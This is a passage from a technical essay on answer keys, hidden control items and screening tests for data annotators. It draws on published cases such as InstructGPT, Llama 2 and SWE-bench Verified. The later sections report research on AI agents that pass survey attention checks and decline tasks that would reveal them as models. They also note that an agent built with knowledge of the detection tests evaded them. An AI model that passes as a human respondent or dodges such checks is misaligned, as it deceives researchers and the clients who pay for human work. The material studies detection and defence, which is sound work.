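$$x_{ij} = \mu_i + b_j + \xi_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the true value, $b_j$ is the worker's bias, such as a habit of guessing $5 too low, and $\xi_{ij}$ is random error. The project calculates each worker's average error on the hidden checks, or control items, and subtracts it from her other estimates. If each worker answers $\ell$ items, of which $k$ are controls, the final error is proportional to

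$$\frac{1}{\ell-k}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Adding controls increases the first part, because they take the place of real work, and reduces the second, because they give more information about each worker's bias. The best $k$ is close to the square root of $\ell$, which agrees with the rule of thumb for checking people who label a lot. For a worker who answers 100 items, the best $k$ is nine.

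The exact number isn't critical. By this formula, the error is only 3 per cent higher with five controls than with nine, and 14 per cent higher with 25, but it is 65 per cent higher with just one. Bloomberg's minimum of 5 per cent therefore works well for someone who does 100 items but is more than necessary for someone who does thousands. If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the project has more to learn about each of them, and the best number for 100 items rises to about 15.

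Projects need fewer controls if they also score workers by their agreement with each other. The best number per worker is then roughly $\ell/\sqrt{n_t}$, where $\ell$ is the number of items each worker labels and $n_t$ is the number of real items. With 100 items per worker and 10,000 real items, that is one control per worker. Some controls are still necessary because if everyone guesses $5 too low, their agreement won't reveal the error.

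Using fewer controls depends on having the right model of the errors workers make. When Liu and colleagues simulated biased workers but analyzed the results with a model that assumed no bias, the joint method needed almost half of all items to be controls, and it still did worse than scoring workers on the controls alone.

They also tried both methods on real estimates. When 155 students guessed the prices of household goods, all of them tended to guess too low. The 386 people who predicted the results of American football games had no common bias, but some were more erratic than others. The square-root rule fitted the football data well. For the prices, the best number of controls was somewhat higher than the rule predicted, but following the rule reduced accuracy only slightly.

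The rule is meant for adjusting people's answers, and it gives too few checks to decide whom to remove. With nine checks and a pass mark of 75 per cent, a worker who is right 70 per cent of the time has a 46 per cent chance of staying. The theory also deals with numerical estimates, not choices such as "positive" or "negative", where there is usually no bias to subtract.

### When annotators adjust to the test

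All these calculations treat an annotator's accuracy as fixed. But annotators can choose how hard to work, and a bonus or the threat of removal gives them a reason to work just hard enough to pass. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* analyzes this as a game. The company announces a base payment and a bonus for passing a test on $n$ golden questions (hidden checks). The annotator then chooses the level of effort that best balances her expected pay against the trouble of working.

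If effort were fixed, adding checks would quickly remove luck from the result, and an annotator comfortably above the pass mark would soon be almost certain to pass. But an annotator who knows this may work less, and adding checks without raising the mark makes it safer for her to do so. If the mark is 75 per cent, someone who lets her accuracy slip to 80 per cent has about a one in four chance of failing with 30 checks, but only about a one in 70 chance with 300.

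To keep the annotator's effort up, the company has to move the pass mark closer to the accuracy it wants as it adds checks, so even an annotator who works properly is never far from failing. The paper proves that, with the best possible contract, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of checks. Going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the variance by a little more than half. If the annotator's effort were fixed, the variance would shrink exponentially, so a variance of 0.1 with 25 checks would fall to about 0.0001 with 100.

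The result assumes an annotator who knows the rules, dislikes risk and calculates well. Real annotators probably don't calculate so precisely, but they do learn what a client checks, as they did at CrowdFlower.

The researchers derive two criteria for golden questions from their model. The answer should be highly certain, and the question should look like the ordinary ones and come from the same distribution. These criteria conflict because the questions with the most certain answers are usually the easiest. To find golden questions, the researchers select the pairs of AI responses for which a reward model has the highest confidence that one is better, and they suggest that experts then review the selection. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90 per cent of the most certain tenth of pairs. They recommend using a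 few dozen to a hundred golden questions.

To test whether similarity helps, they asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two AI responses in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the checks were ordinary pairs with a clear answer. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added sentence that identified the attention check and gave the response to choose.

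| Type of check | Accuracy on other pairs, passed both checks | Accuracy on other pairs, failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Announced, with instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary pairs separated careful and careless people somewhat better. But each person's accuracy was measured on only seven pairs, so one more mistake lowers it by 14 points, and the two differences are only four points apart. The result is plausible but far from certain.

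To pass one of the announced checks, people had to choose a response that suggested posting hurtful comments about a former partner, although their task was to choose the safer response. This was a strange test of care, because someone who skimmed the question but compared the two responses carefully would have failed it.

The seven other pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show who would judge difficult pairs well. It also doesn't show that the checks made anyone work harder, because everyone was offered the same bonus. Testing that would require a comparison group with no bonus or a different number of checks.

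## Answer keys written by developers and domain experts

Wrong gold answers do the most harm to accurate candidates, the ones a test is meant to find. On a test of 30 yes-or-no questions with a pass mark of 25, someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance of passing. If three of the gold answers are wrong, her chance drops to 55 per cent, because she loses a point whenever she answers one of those three correctly. For someone who is right 70 per cent of the time, the chance falls only from 8 per cent to 3 per cent.

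DeepMind reduced this risk by testing candidates only on solutions where three researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Many of the judgments that AI companies pay for are less clear-cut, such as which of two replies is more helpful or whether a joke is offensive. These judgments still need an answer key, which some projects have left to experienced labelers and others to their own developers or subject specialists.

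### Trusted labelers at Scale AI, 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI project that trained a language model on people's choices. Labelers read a passage and chose from four options. In one task they picked the most positive continuation of a book passage, and in another the best summary of a Reddit post.

OpenAI bought the labels from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The researchers supplied instructions and about 100 comparisons they had answered themselves, but Scale produced most of the answer key. It taught the task to a few trusted labelers, had them judge many items, and kept the items on which several agreed. It then mixed these items into the work of freelancers as hidden checks and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

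Agreement is a good way to find correct answers when people's mistakes are independent. Suppose three trusted labelers each pick the best of four options 60 per cent of the time and otherwise choose at random among the other three. They will all agree on about 22 per cent of the items, and about 97 per cent of those answers will be right. But if all three use the same shortcut, they will make the same mistakes, and the answer key will include them.

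The instructions told the freelance labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the text. The labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 84 per cent of news articles and 96 per cent of Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers mainly checked whether a summary was copied. This check is quick, and copied summaries are usually accurate. Nobody knows whether the trusted labelers did the same.

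To measure the quality of the labels, two of the researchers answered 100 items that five labelers had also answered.

| Who is compared | Same choice, positive continuation | Same choice, Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text puts agreement between researchers and labelers at 38 and 46 per cent, but the appendix, which has the full breakdown shown here, is probably right. By either set of figures, the labelers matched the researchers far less often than the researchers matched each other. On the summaries, labelers also agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut, but the gap is only eight points, with margins of error of two and five points.

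The researchers agreed with one another on only about 60 per cent of ordinary items. If one of them had written an answer key for such items, a candidate who judged exactly as well as the researchers would probably have failed a test with a pass mark of 75 per cent.

The checks also became easier to recognize as the model changed, because Scale had drawn them from the original model's output. In an earlier version of the task, labelers had rated each text from 1 to 10. When most good ratings were 7 or 8, a labeler could pass the filter with a simple strategy, such as always giving a rating in that range.

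### InstructGPT's screening test

OpenAI's researchers wrote the answer key themselves for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe selecting about 40 contractors from Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. They wanted people who would notice harmful responses and understand what might upset different groups.

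| What candidates did | How the researchers judged it | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged text that could arouse strong negative feelings | Agreement with the researchers' labels | 75% |
| Ranked several responses by quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
| Wrote responses to sensitive prompts | Average score from 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Named the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | Overall impression | None |

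The cutoffs were "soft" because the researchers made the final choice by judgment, after removing candidates' names from the data. Using judgment was sensible because 75 per cent is a demanding standard for rankings. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time. Unless the test used clearer cases than that project did, some of the researchers could have scored below 75 per cent themselves.

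Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors without screening them. The unscreened labelers agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, and the screened ones did 72.6 per cent of the time. On Mechanical Turk, by contrast, screened summary raters agreed far more than unscreened ones.

The result doesn't mean the screening made people worse. The test selected labelers who agreed with the researchers, but those labelers could still disagree with each other on the work. Labelers chosen for their attention to different groups' sensitivities may also notice different problems in the same response. If the two groups of labelers judged different comparisons, one set may have been easier.

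Overall agreement is also a poor measure of a test aimed at sensitive content, because only about 7 per cent of the prompts used to train the reward model contained any. If the screening had raised agreement on those prompts by 20 percentage points and changed nothing else, overall agreement would have risen by only 1.4 points. The comparison still counts against using agreement between labelers as evidence that a screening test works.

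The unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened ones did, so the screened group's general preferences weren't unique to it. The screening test still mattered because most comparisons had only one labeler, with no majority vote to correct someone who misunderstood the task.

### Llama 2's four tests

Meta gave a longer series of tests to the people who wrote and compared responses for its Llama 2 models. Its report, *Llama 2* (2023), gives the pass mark for each test.

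| Test | Content | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
| 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with the team on more than 26 |
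| 4 | Written responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

The first test is an ordinary language exam. The others also measure whether a candidate shares the company's view of a good response. For the third, Meta collected answers from different members of its team before it tested anyone. This is better than relying on one person, but *Llama 2* doesn't explain how Meta combined the answers into a single key, or what it did with questions the team disagreed on.

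"More than 26" means at least 27 of 31, or 87 per cent. A candidate who agrees with the key 90 per cent of the time would have about an 81 per cent chance of passing, and one who agrees 80 per cent of the time would have a 23 per cent chance. Requiring several tests in a row also increases false rejections. Someone with an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each of four tests has a 41 per cent chance of passing them all.

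Even after annotators passed the tests, content managers reviewed their annotations before Meta used them for training. The managers corrected small faults and rejected work that needed major changes, with written feedback. They could catch careless annotators who had passed the tests, but were less likely to notice faults in the guidelines because they were applying the same guidelines themselves.

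### What agreement with a developer measures

A candidate's score on these tests shows how often she makes the choices that the developers would make. A company training a product has good reason to select people on that basis. One of Meta's safety evaluation prompts asks about the mechanics of starting a car without a key. Llama 2 declined to discuss hotwiring, while a Google model explained how to do it with a screwdriver. A locksmith and a police officer might disagree about which response is better, but the company has to choose. If half its labelers reward refusals and half reward explanations, the model gets contradictory training. An annotator who applies the company's rule is doing her job well, even if she would have written a different rule.

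When such a rule changes, the answer key has to change too. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ranking a helpful but risky response at the top could therefore have been correct for training data but an error in the final evaluations.

The objection to answer keys written by developers and domain experts is that written rules don't decide every item. Where they don't, the key records its writer's opinions, and annotators are removed for disagreeing with them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training methods that use human feedback, describes it as standard screening to keep only labelers who agree closely with experts. It also cites evidence that current language models reflect Western views more than others.

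A small systematic difference of opinion can have a large effect on who qualifies. Suppose 100 people, all equally careful, take a 40-question test with a pass mark of 75 per cent. Eighty of them agree with the key on 90 per cent of the questions on average. The other 20 come from a community that disagrees with the key on eight questions, and they agree with it on 90 per cent of the remaining 32 on average. Nearly all of the 80 pass, but only about seven of the 20 do. The community's share falls from 20 per cent of the candidates to about 8 per cent of the annotators. The annotators will then agree with each other more, and the company may conclude that the eight questions weren't controversial.

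Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labelers didn't represent everyone who would use the model. They suggested giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, but a company can't do this with people its test has turned away. Their own first and fourth criteria could conflict if a candidate recognized an insult that the researchers didn't know. Her knowledge would be useful for the fourth criterion, but she would lose a point on the first for flagging the insult.

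A project can avoid much of this by testing only questions that its written rules answer. When a user asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of candy, Llama 2 treated the request as one for illegal drugs and refused. No reasonable policy supports that refusal, so a candidate who approves it has misunderstood either the request or the policy. The car question is fair if the guidelines specify how to handle hotwiring. If they don't, the answer shows the candidate's opinion, which the project can record without scoring it.

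### SWE-bench Verified and its later audit

Programming seems better suited to an answer key, because a computer can run a program to see whether it works. In SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI coding, a model reads a description of a real software problem and tries to fix it. The answer key is a set of hidden tests that the fix must pass, and these tests come from the programmers who originally solved the problem.

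By 2024, OpenAI suspected that many of the tests were unfair. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 of the tasks. Its own engineers first carefully labeled 50 tasks for onboarding tests. The developers received detailed feedback and had to pass these onboarding tests before starting, but OpenAI didn't publish the pass mark or say how many people failed.

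Three developers then reviewed each task independently. They rated how badly the description lacked necessary information and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, each on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and removed any task with a 2 or a 3, as well as tasks with other major problems. This eliminated 68.3 per cent of the tasks. About 540 remained, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified.

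OpenAI made the rule strict on purpose, accepting the loss of some sound tasks to have more confidence in those it kept. If each developer wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the sound tasks, independently of the others, the rule would discard 27 per cent of them.

Many flawed tasks got through anyway. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they found. They judged that 59.4 per cent had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

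In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't part of the task described. One task's description covered a single mathematical bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

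The 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests are a common reason for failure, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number 82, or at least 16 per cent of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't pick may contain more.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many flawed tasks the developers missed. If the 540 or so surviving tasks had flaws at that minimum rate, about 88 flawed tasks got past all three reviewers, while the process removed about 1,160 tasks. If every removed task was flawed, the three reviewers together missed about 7 per cent of the flawed tasks; if some removed tasks were sound, they missed a higher share. Three reviewers working independently would together miss 7 per cent if each missed about 41 per cent. If they tended to overlook the same flaws, each may have missed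 fewer.

The audit therefore shows that an expert key, feedback and three reviews weren't enough to keep out bad tasks. It doesn't show that the onboarding test admitted the wrong people, since a developer can pass a fair test and still overlook one function name in a long file. To judge the test, researchers would need to compare developers' scores with the flaws they later missed, or compare their work with that of developers who hadn't taken the test.

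The answer key could also have missed the same flaws as the developers. If the engineers who labeled the 50 tasks didn't compare every name in the tests with the description, the developers would have learned from their feedback to skip that step. Or the developers may have noticed some of the flaws and rated them 1, which counted as minor. The auditors had an easier job because they had twice as many reviewers per task and were given tasks selected as likely to have problems. OpenAI could hardly have made such a selection in 2024, when its GPT-4o model solved only 33.2 per cent of the benchmark and most failures were probably due to the model's limitations rather than flawed tasks.

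OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited that too by examining models' failed attempts for signs of flawed tasks. It found that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. The Decoder gives the example of a task whose description asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. The programmers had written these tests to check a particular change to their own software, not as a general standard for other people's solutions.

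### Specialists in POLLUX and MultiProSE

Two projects from 2025 relied on people trained in the subject. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) created POLLUX, a benchmark of how well AI systems write in Russian. They selected, trained and examined experts for ten panels in fields such as literature, journalism, law and programming. Some panels had dedicated supervisors. The panels helped develop the scoring criteria, so specialists in official documents helped decide what counts as a good official letter.

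Experts scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion and had to write a reason for the score. Such reasons are very useful for marking an exam because they let an examiner distinguish between candidates who give the same score. Suppose the answer key gives a legal letter a 2 and two candidates give it a 1. If one explains that the letter relies on a law that is no longer in force, the key is probably wrong. If the other complains that the letter sounds stiff, she has probably misunderstood the genre.

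Specialists also disagree. In 9.6 per cent of the final data, only two experts had scored a response on a criterion and their scores differed. Martynov and colleagues found that leaving these cases out didn't change the ranking of the AI systems. Disagreements can cancel out in a ranking based on about 160,000 averaged scores, but in a test of 30 questions one doubtful answer can change whether somebody passes.

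Using experts on this scale is expensive. The scoring took 24,447 hours and cost about $262,000, at $10.73 an hour. Writing an answer key costs much less because it needs only a few hundred items.

For *MultiProSE*, Al-Henaki, Al-Khalifa and colleagues (2025) needed sentiment and emotion labels for 8,000 Arabic news texts. One researcher wrote gold answers for about 400 texts, and two language experts reviewed the answers. Fifteen candidates took an exam on 100 of these texts and had to score above 70 per cent on both sentiment and emotion. The project hired the three with the highest scores, all of whom had doctorates.

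Having two outsiders review the key is better than leaving it to one person, but a reviewer who sees the proposed answer may accept one she wouldn't have chosen herself. For example, the key might label the emotion in a news report about a family returning to a ruined house as "sadness". A reviewer could find that reasonable even if she would have chosen "anger" without seeing the key. If she had answered first, the researchers would have discovered that the text has two defensible labels.

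The same 400 texts also supplied 100 hidden checks for each round of the work, and the researchers told annotators when they got one wrong. If the researchers drew each set at random, about 25 of the checks in the first round had already appeared in the exam, and almost 60 of those in the third round had appeared in the exam or an earlier round. Good scores on these repeated texts could partly reflect memory.

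After a trial on about 600 texts, Al-Henaki and colleagues revised the guidelines to resolve differences among the annotators. A revision like this can make an old gold answer wrong, so somebody has to recheck the answers that the new wording affects.

In the finished dataset, the annotators' average kappa was 0.71 for emotion and 0.81 for sentiment. The project had no comparison group, so these figures can't show whether people with doctorates in Arabic literature and related fields would have agreed as well without the exam.

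### How to write and check a key

These projects suggest a procedure for a small team. First, at least two people answer every proposed item without seeing each other's answers or the intended one, and write a short reason for each answer. At least one of them should not have written the guidelines, because the person who wrote them knows what they were supposed to mean. A language model can provide an extra set of answers. Items with planted errors also need a second reader, in case the original text has other errors.

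The team then discusses the items on which the drafts differ. If one person recognizes that she made a mistake, the item can stay. If the guidelines were unclear, the team has to rewrite the unclear passage and recheck any other items that depend on it. Taking a majority vote without hearing the reasons would hide unclear guidelines and could overrule the only person who noticed an error.

Sometimes both answers are reasonable, and the key should accept both. Ziegler and colleagues suggest making such cases less common by asking readers to describe what is wrong with a text instead of choosing between texts. If a summary has a wrong date and leaves out the main point, two readers may disagree about which fault is worse, but each will probably accept that the other found a real one. The key can then list both faults and give credit for either.

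Next, the team gives the test to real candidates and compares the answers of the strongest and weakest with the key. Here is an invented example with ten candidates in each group.

| Item | Strong candidates who match the key | Weak candidates who match the key | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date that contradicts the article | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Keep it |
| The better of two polite replies | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Accept both answers or remove it |
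| Whether a joke breaks the rules | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Review the key, which is probably wrong |
| A word translated in the wrong sense | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Keep it if experts can demonstrate the error |

The audits of the coding benchmarks used the same principle. Once models were good enough, the tasks they kept failing were a good place to look for bad tests.

Disagreement from strong candidates is a reason to recheck an item, and to remove it if it is a question of judgment whose answer the team can't defend, but it doesn't justify removing every hard item. Most of the strong candidates missed the mistranslated word in the example, but the error is real, and the project may need people who can find such errors. Removing every item like it would leave a test as easy as spotting the random words in the translation studies.

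Another weakness of the comparison is that the team identifies strong candidates by their scores against the key it is trying to check. If the key contains a systematic mistake, people who share that mistake will look strong. Leaving the item under review out of the candidates' scores helps, as does including a few people whose ability is known from other work. Reading the reasons given by candidates who disagree with the key helps more. For an exam like MultiProSE's, with 15 candidates and 100 texts, an average score of 80 per cent would leave 300 mismatches to read, which would take five hours at a minute each.

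Some faults in the answer key will appear only after the test is in use, so annotators need a way to contest an answer, as workers could at CrowdFlower. The team should rescore past tests after every correction, as Appen's platform does, and reset the pass mark if it removes hard items.

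## Language models as answer key, test-taker and substitute annotator

A team that can't pay experts to write hundreds of gold answers can generate them with a language model in an afternoon. Candidates can use the same model to take the test. If the model passes, the team may question whether it needs to hire people.

### A model as the answer key

In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) had students label car adverts from the British site Autotrader. For each feature mentioned in an advert, a student saw about 16 entries from the manufacturer's catalogue and selected the ones that matched. Usually one entry is right, but several can be, because a catalogue may list the same equipment under different names.

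To check the students' work, the researchers first had Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash redo 1,301 of the students' records. The model and the students agreed with a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.64 between two students. Pairs of students had only 108 mentions in common, so the researchers claim only that the model is as reliable as one more annotator. They had also adjusted the model's instructions on those 1,301 records to match the students better, which could have raised the agreement. But kappa was almost the same, 0.69, when the model redid all 5,440 records.

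They then scored 44 annotator identities against the model. They had decided in advance to flag an annotator only for poor agreement with both the model and other people. They flagged nobody, because the annotators had so little work in common that there were only 118 pairs of human answers to compare, about six per annotator.

The researchers removed two identities anyway, based on evidence from the model. One was a pilot session with six records and a kappa of 0.03, and the other had 24 records and a kappa of 0.23. The researchers read the records and found that both had habitually selected bundles of unrelated entries, such as a power socket and a leather steering wheel for the word "Alarm".

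Fixing a rule in advance stops researchers from choosing a threshold that gives the result they want, but there must be enough data to apply the rule. Counting the shared records before scoring anyone would have revealed the problem here. The team could then have given every student 20 shared records, or written a second rule for annotators with too few, such as a manual review of anyone whose kappa with the model was below 0.3. Instead, it removed those who were "clearly poor", and it is unclear whether a kappa of 0.30 would have counted as poor. The original rule was still useful because it lets readers see that the team changed its standard.

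The removals were probably right, but mainly because of the manual review, since six records are too few to judge anyone by a score. An annotator who matches the model exactly two-thirds of the time, the average in this project, would match it on two or fewer of six records about one time in ten. The researchers report that agreement between the model and the annotators rose slightly after the removals, from 0.687 to 0.693, but removing people for disagreeing with the model was bound to raise it. Agreement between people didn't change.

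### When the model is wrong

Using a model as the answer key penalizes annotators who are right where the model is wrong. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 items correctly. An expert gets 97 right, including the ten the model got wrong, so she matches the model on 87. A weaker annotator makes the same ten mistakes as the model and two of his own, so he gets 88 right but matches the model on 98. With a pass mark of 90, the project would reject the expert and hire the weaker annotator.

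Ventirozos and colleagues had two other models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, check 1,445 of Gemini's selections. They rejected 1.5 and 2.3 per cent respectively. Both models rejected 17 of the same selections, all of them real mistakes, such as matching "Speed Limiter" with "Cruise Control". Nobody checked how often Gemini had missed an entry it should have selected.

Gemini's answers were also a safer answer key for records with few selections. They matched the students' answers exactly on at least 74 per cent of records with zero or one selection, but on only 14 per cent of those with four or more. An audit attributed most of the disagreements on records with several selections to student error. Even so, a project could score annotators only on the simpler records, 78 per cent of the total, and have a person read the rest.

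People and models can disagree far more than this. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers and six language models judged from tweets how long the person posting would stay in the city. The researchers used MACE to find the least competent worker in each batch, discarded that worker's answers, and repeated this until alpha among the rest reached 0.6. They also dropped two models whose kappa with the others was below 0.2.

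After this filtering the workers had an average alpha of 0.68, but their combined answer matched the models' combined answer on only 36 per cent of tweets. Kappa between the two groups, calculated from the published table, was −0.17, which is worse than chance. The two groups made different mistakes. For a tweet about a lockdown birthday in Manhattan, the models answered "1-30 days", because a quarantine usually lasts two weeks, while the workers correctly labelled the author a resident. For a tweet about buying supplies for a church's summer Bible school, the models correctly answered that the author was a resident, while the workers answered "0-24 hours", apparently thinking of the visit to the church. If either group's combined answers had been used as the answer key, most of the other group's would have been marked wrong.

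The two-part rule in *Auto-Features* was therefore sensible, even though the data couldn't support it. An expert who disagrees with the model but agrees with other good annotators should stay. A low score against a model is a good reason to read an annotator's work, but not to remove them without reading it. In the example with 100 items, an annotator can be sure of a perfect score only by getting the answers from the same model.

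### AI agents and attention checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in online surveys. It used OpenAI's o4-mini and one set of general instructions, with no guidance on particular questions. Each run used an invented person's age, education, income and other details. Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks from published research, which tested whether it followed instructions, understood a passage or could reason. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 answers over 300 runs, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent, and made no errors on 18 of the 20 checks.

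Westwood also gave the agent tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as translating into Mandarin or writing computer code. Completing them would reveal that the respondent was a model, but the agent declined 97.7 per cent of the time, as an ordinary person would.

The experiment shows that an agent can pass these checks, but it didn't measure how many workers use one. o4-mini is now an old model, so its ten errors are no reason to keep relying on the checks.

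### How many workers use models

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, requiring an approval rate above 98 per cent on both. They suspected people of using a language model if they copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted in at least as many answers as there were open questions, or admitted to it. Despite the same approval requirement, these criteria flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8 per cent) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84 per cent). Some of those who admitted it may just have been clicking at random, but without their admissions the Mechanical Turk figure would still be about 80 per cent.

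Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) give newer and broader figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests for AI agents on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that many agents failed but almost no people did. People often failed some of the other tests, which would have wrongly flagged ordinary respondents as AI agents.

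| Who took the survey | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |

The difference between the Prolific respondents and the people tested in person could be chance. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4 per cent of people, about 4 per cent of the Prolific respondents and about 40 per cent of those on Mechanical Turk were agents. Xu and Malkin's figure for Mechanical Turk is twice as high, partly because they also counted people who took the survey themselves but had a model write some of their answers. Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss such people.

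Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate their case and confuse several different risks. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but figures from Zhang's university-based team support a milder view of that platform. Higher estimates of language model use often rest on weaker evidence. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 per cent of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. People also copy text for other reasons, such as looking up an unfamiliar term, so Xu and Malkin don't suspect someone over a single copy or paste.

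Ordinary fraud also continues. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman found that many apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English, and that people were buying and selling Mechanical Turk accounts on Facebook. Someone who buys an account also gets any qualifications its first owner earned.

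### Which tests this weakens

All these figures come from surveys, and nobody in these studies labeled AI output for a living. An annotator may have more to lose if a client catches her using a model, but she also has more work to hand over to it.

Attention checks have lost most of their value against anyone who gives the whole task to a model. Unsupervised online tests with definite answers are also weak if a current model can find the seeded error, such as a changed date or a wrong line of algebra. Workers who once needed others to share the gold answers can now get many of them from a model. Hidden checks will later expose a worker who uses a model only for the qualification test, but a worker who uses it for everything will pass those checks too, and the project will pay human rates for a model's labels.

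Known-answer questions still catch some people who use models. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph everyone had just read. Three current models answered it correctly, but only 67 per cent of the suspected model users did, compared with 91 per cent of the others. Many of the suspected users had probably used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

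A designer can also include items that popular models get wrong. Suppose a model makes a mistake on each of ten items, and honest annotators make the same mistake one time in five. An honest annotator would then make six or more of the model's ten mistakes only 0.6 per cent of the time. But some people may have misconceptions that lead them to the same wrong answers, and the designer needs new items whenever a new model gets the old ones right.

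### How well the defenses work

The simplest defense is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, the number of suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none in 50, which could be chance. In February 2026, the researchers also tested the request on commercial AI agents. Claude's agent completed 17 of 30 ordinary surveys but none of the 30 that asked for human answers. Perplexity's completed 21 of the ordinary surveys and 7 of the others, and Gemini's refused them all.

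When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, the estimated share of people using a model fell from 84 per cent to at least 27.5 per cent, although the researchers had to use a different method of detection. But 29 per cent now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Another 14 per cent sent no typing data, probably because they had disabled the script that blocked pasting. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and recording it.

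Typing patterns were the best single test in Zhang and colleagues' study, flagging 37 per cent of the Mechanical Turk respondents and none of the people tested in person. But annotators who only click "correct" or "incorrect" don't type, so this test can't help with much of the work AI companies pay for.

Keeping the tests secret matters too. Outside experts who didn't know which tests the survey contained built six agents to get through it, and the five tests caught them every time. A seventh agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practice on them, always evaded detection. It cost $6.23 per survey, more than the $1 payment, but that gives little protection to a project that pays annotators for months, because the designer would have to do the work only once. A project should change its tests regularly.

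*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for detecting workers who copy a model's answers on multiple-choice labelling tasks. The client has a model label the same items, then measures how far workers agree with each other beyond what the model's labels explain. Among comments that the model calls toxic, for example, two honest workers will tend to reject the same few labels, while two workers who copy the model will accept them all. The method worked on real crowdsourced data, but it needs items on which good annotators differ from the model, because on very easy items an honest worker and a copier give the same answers.

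Supervision is probably worthwhile for a test that decides who gets months of work. Xu and Malkin suggest locked-down browsers like those used for exams and, as a last resort, screen recording, though they tried neither. Asking the candidate to explain some of her answers in a short conversation would be less intrusive. None of these methods justifies refusing payment automatically, since even the five best tests would flag about 24 of every 1,000 honest people.

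### The alternative annotator test

If a model can do the work, a project may prefer to use it openly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test for whether this is justified when no gold answers exist. The test requires at least three people to label the same items, typically 50 to 100 of them.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares both her and the model with the rest. When the labels are categories, the model's score on item $x_i$ is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label:

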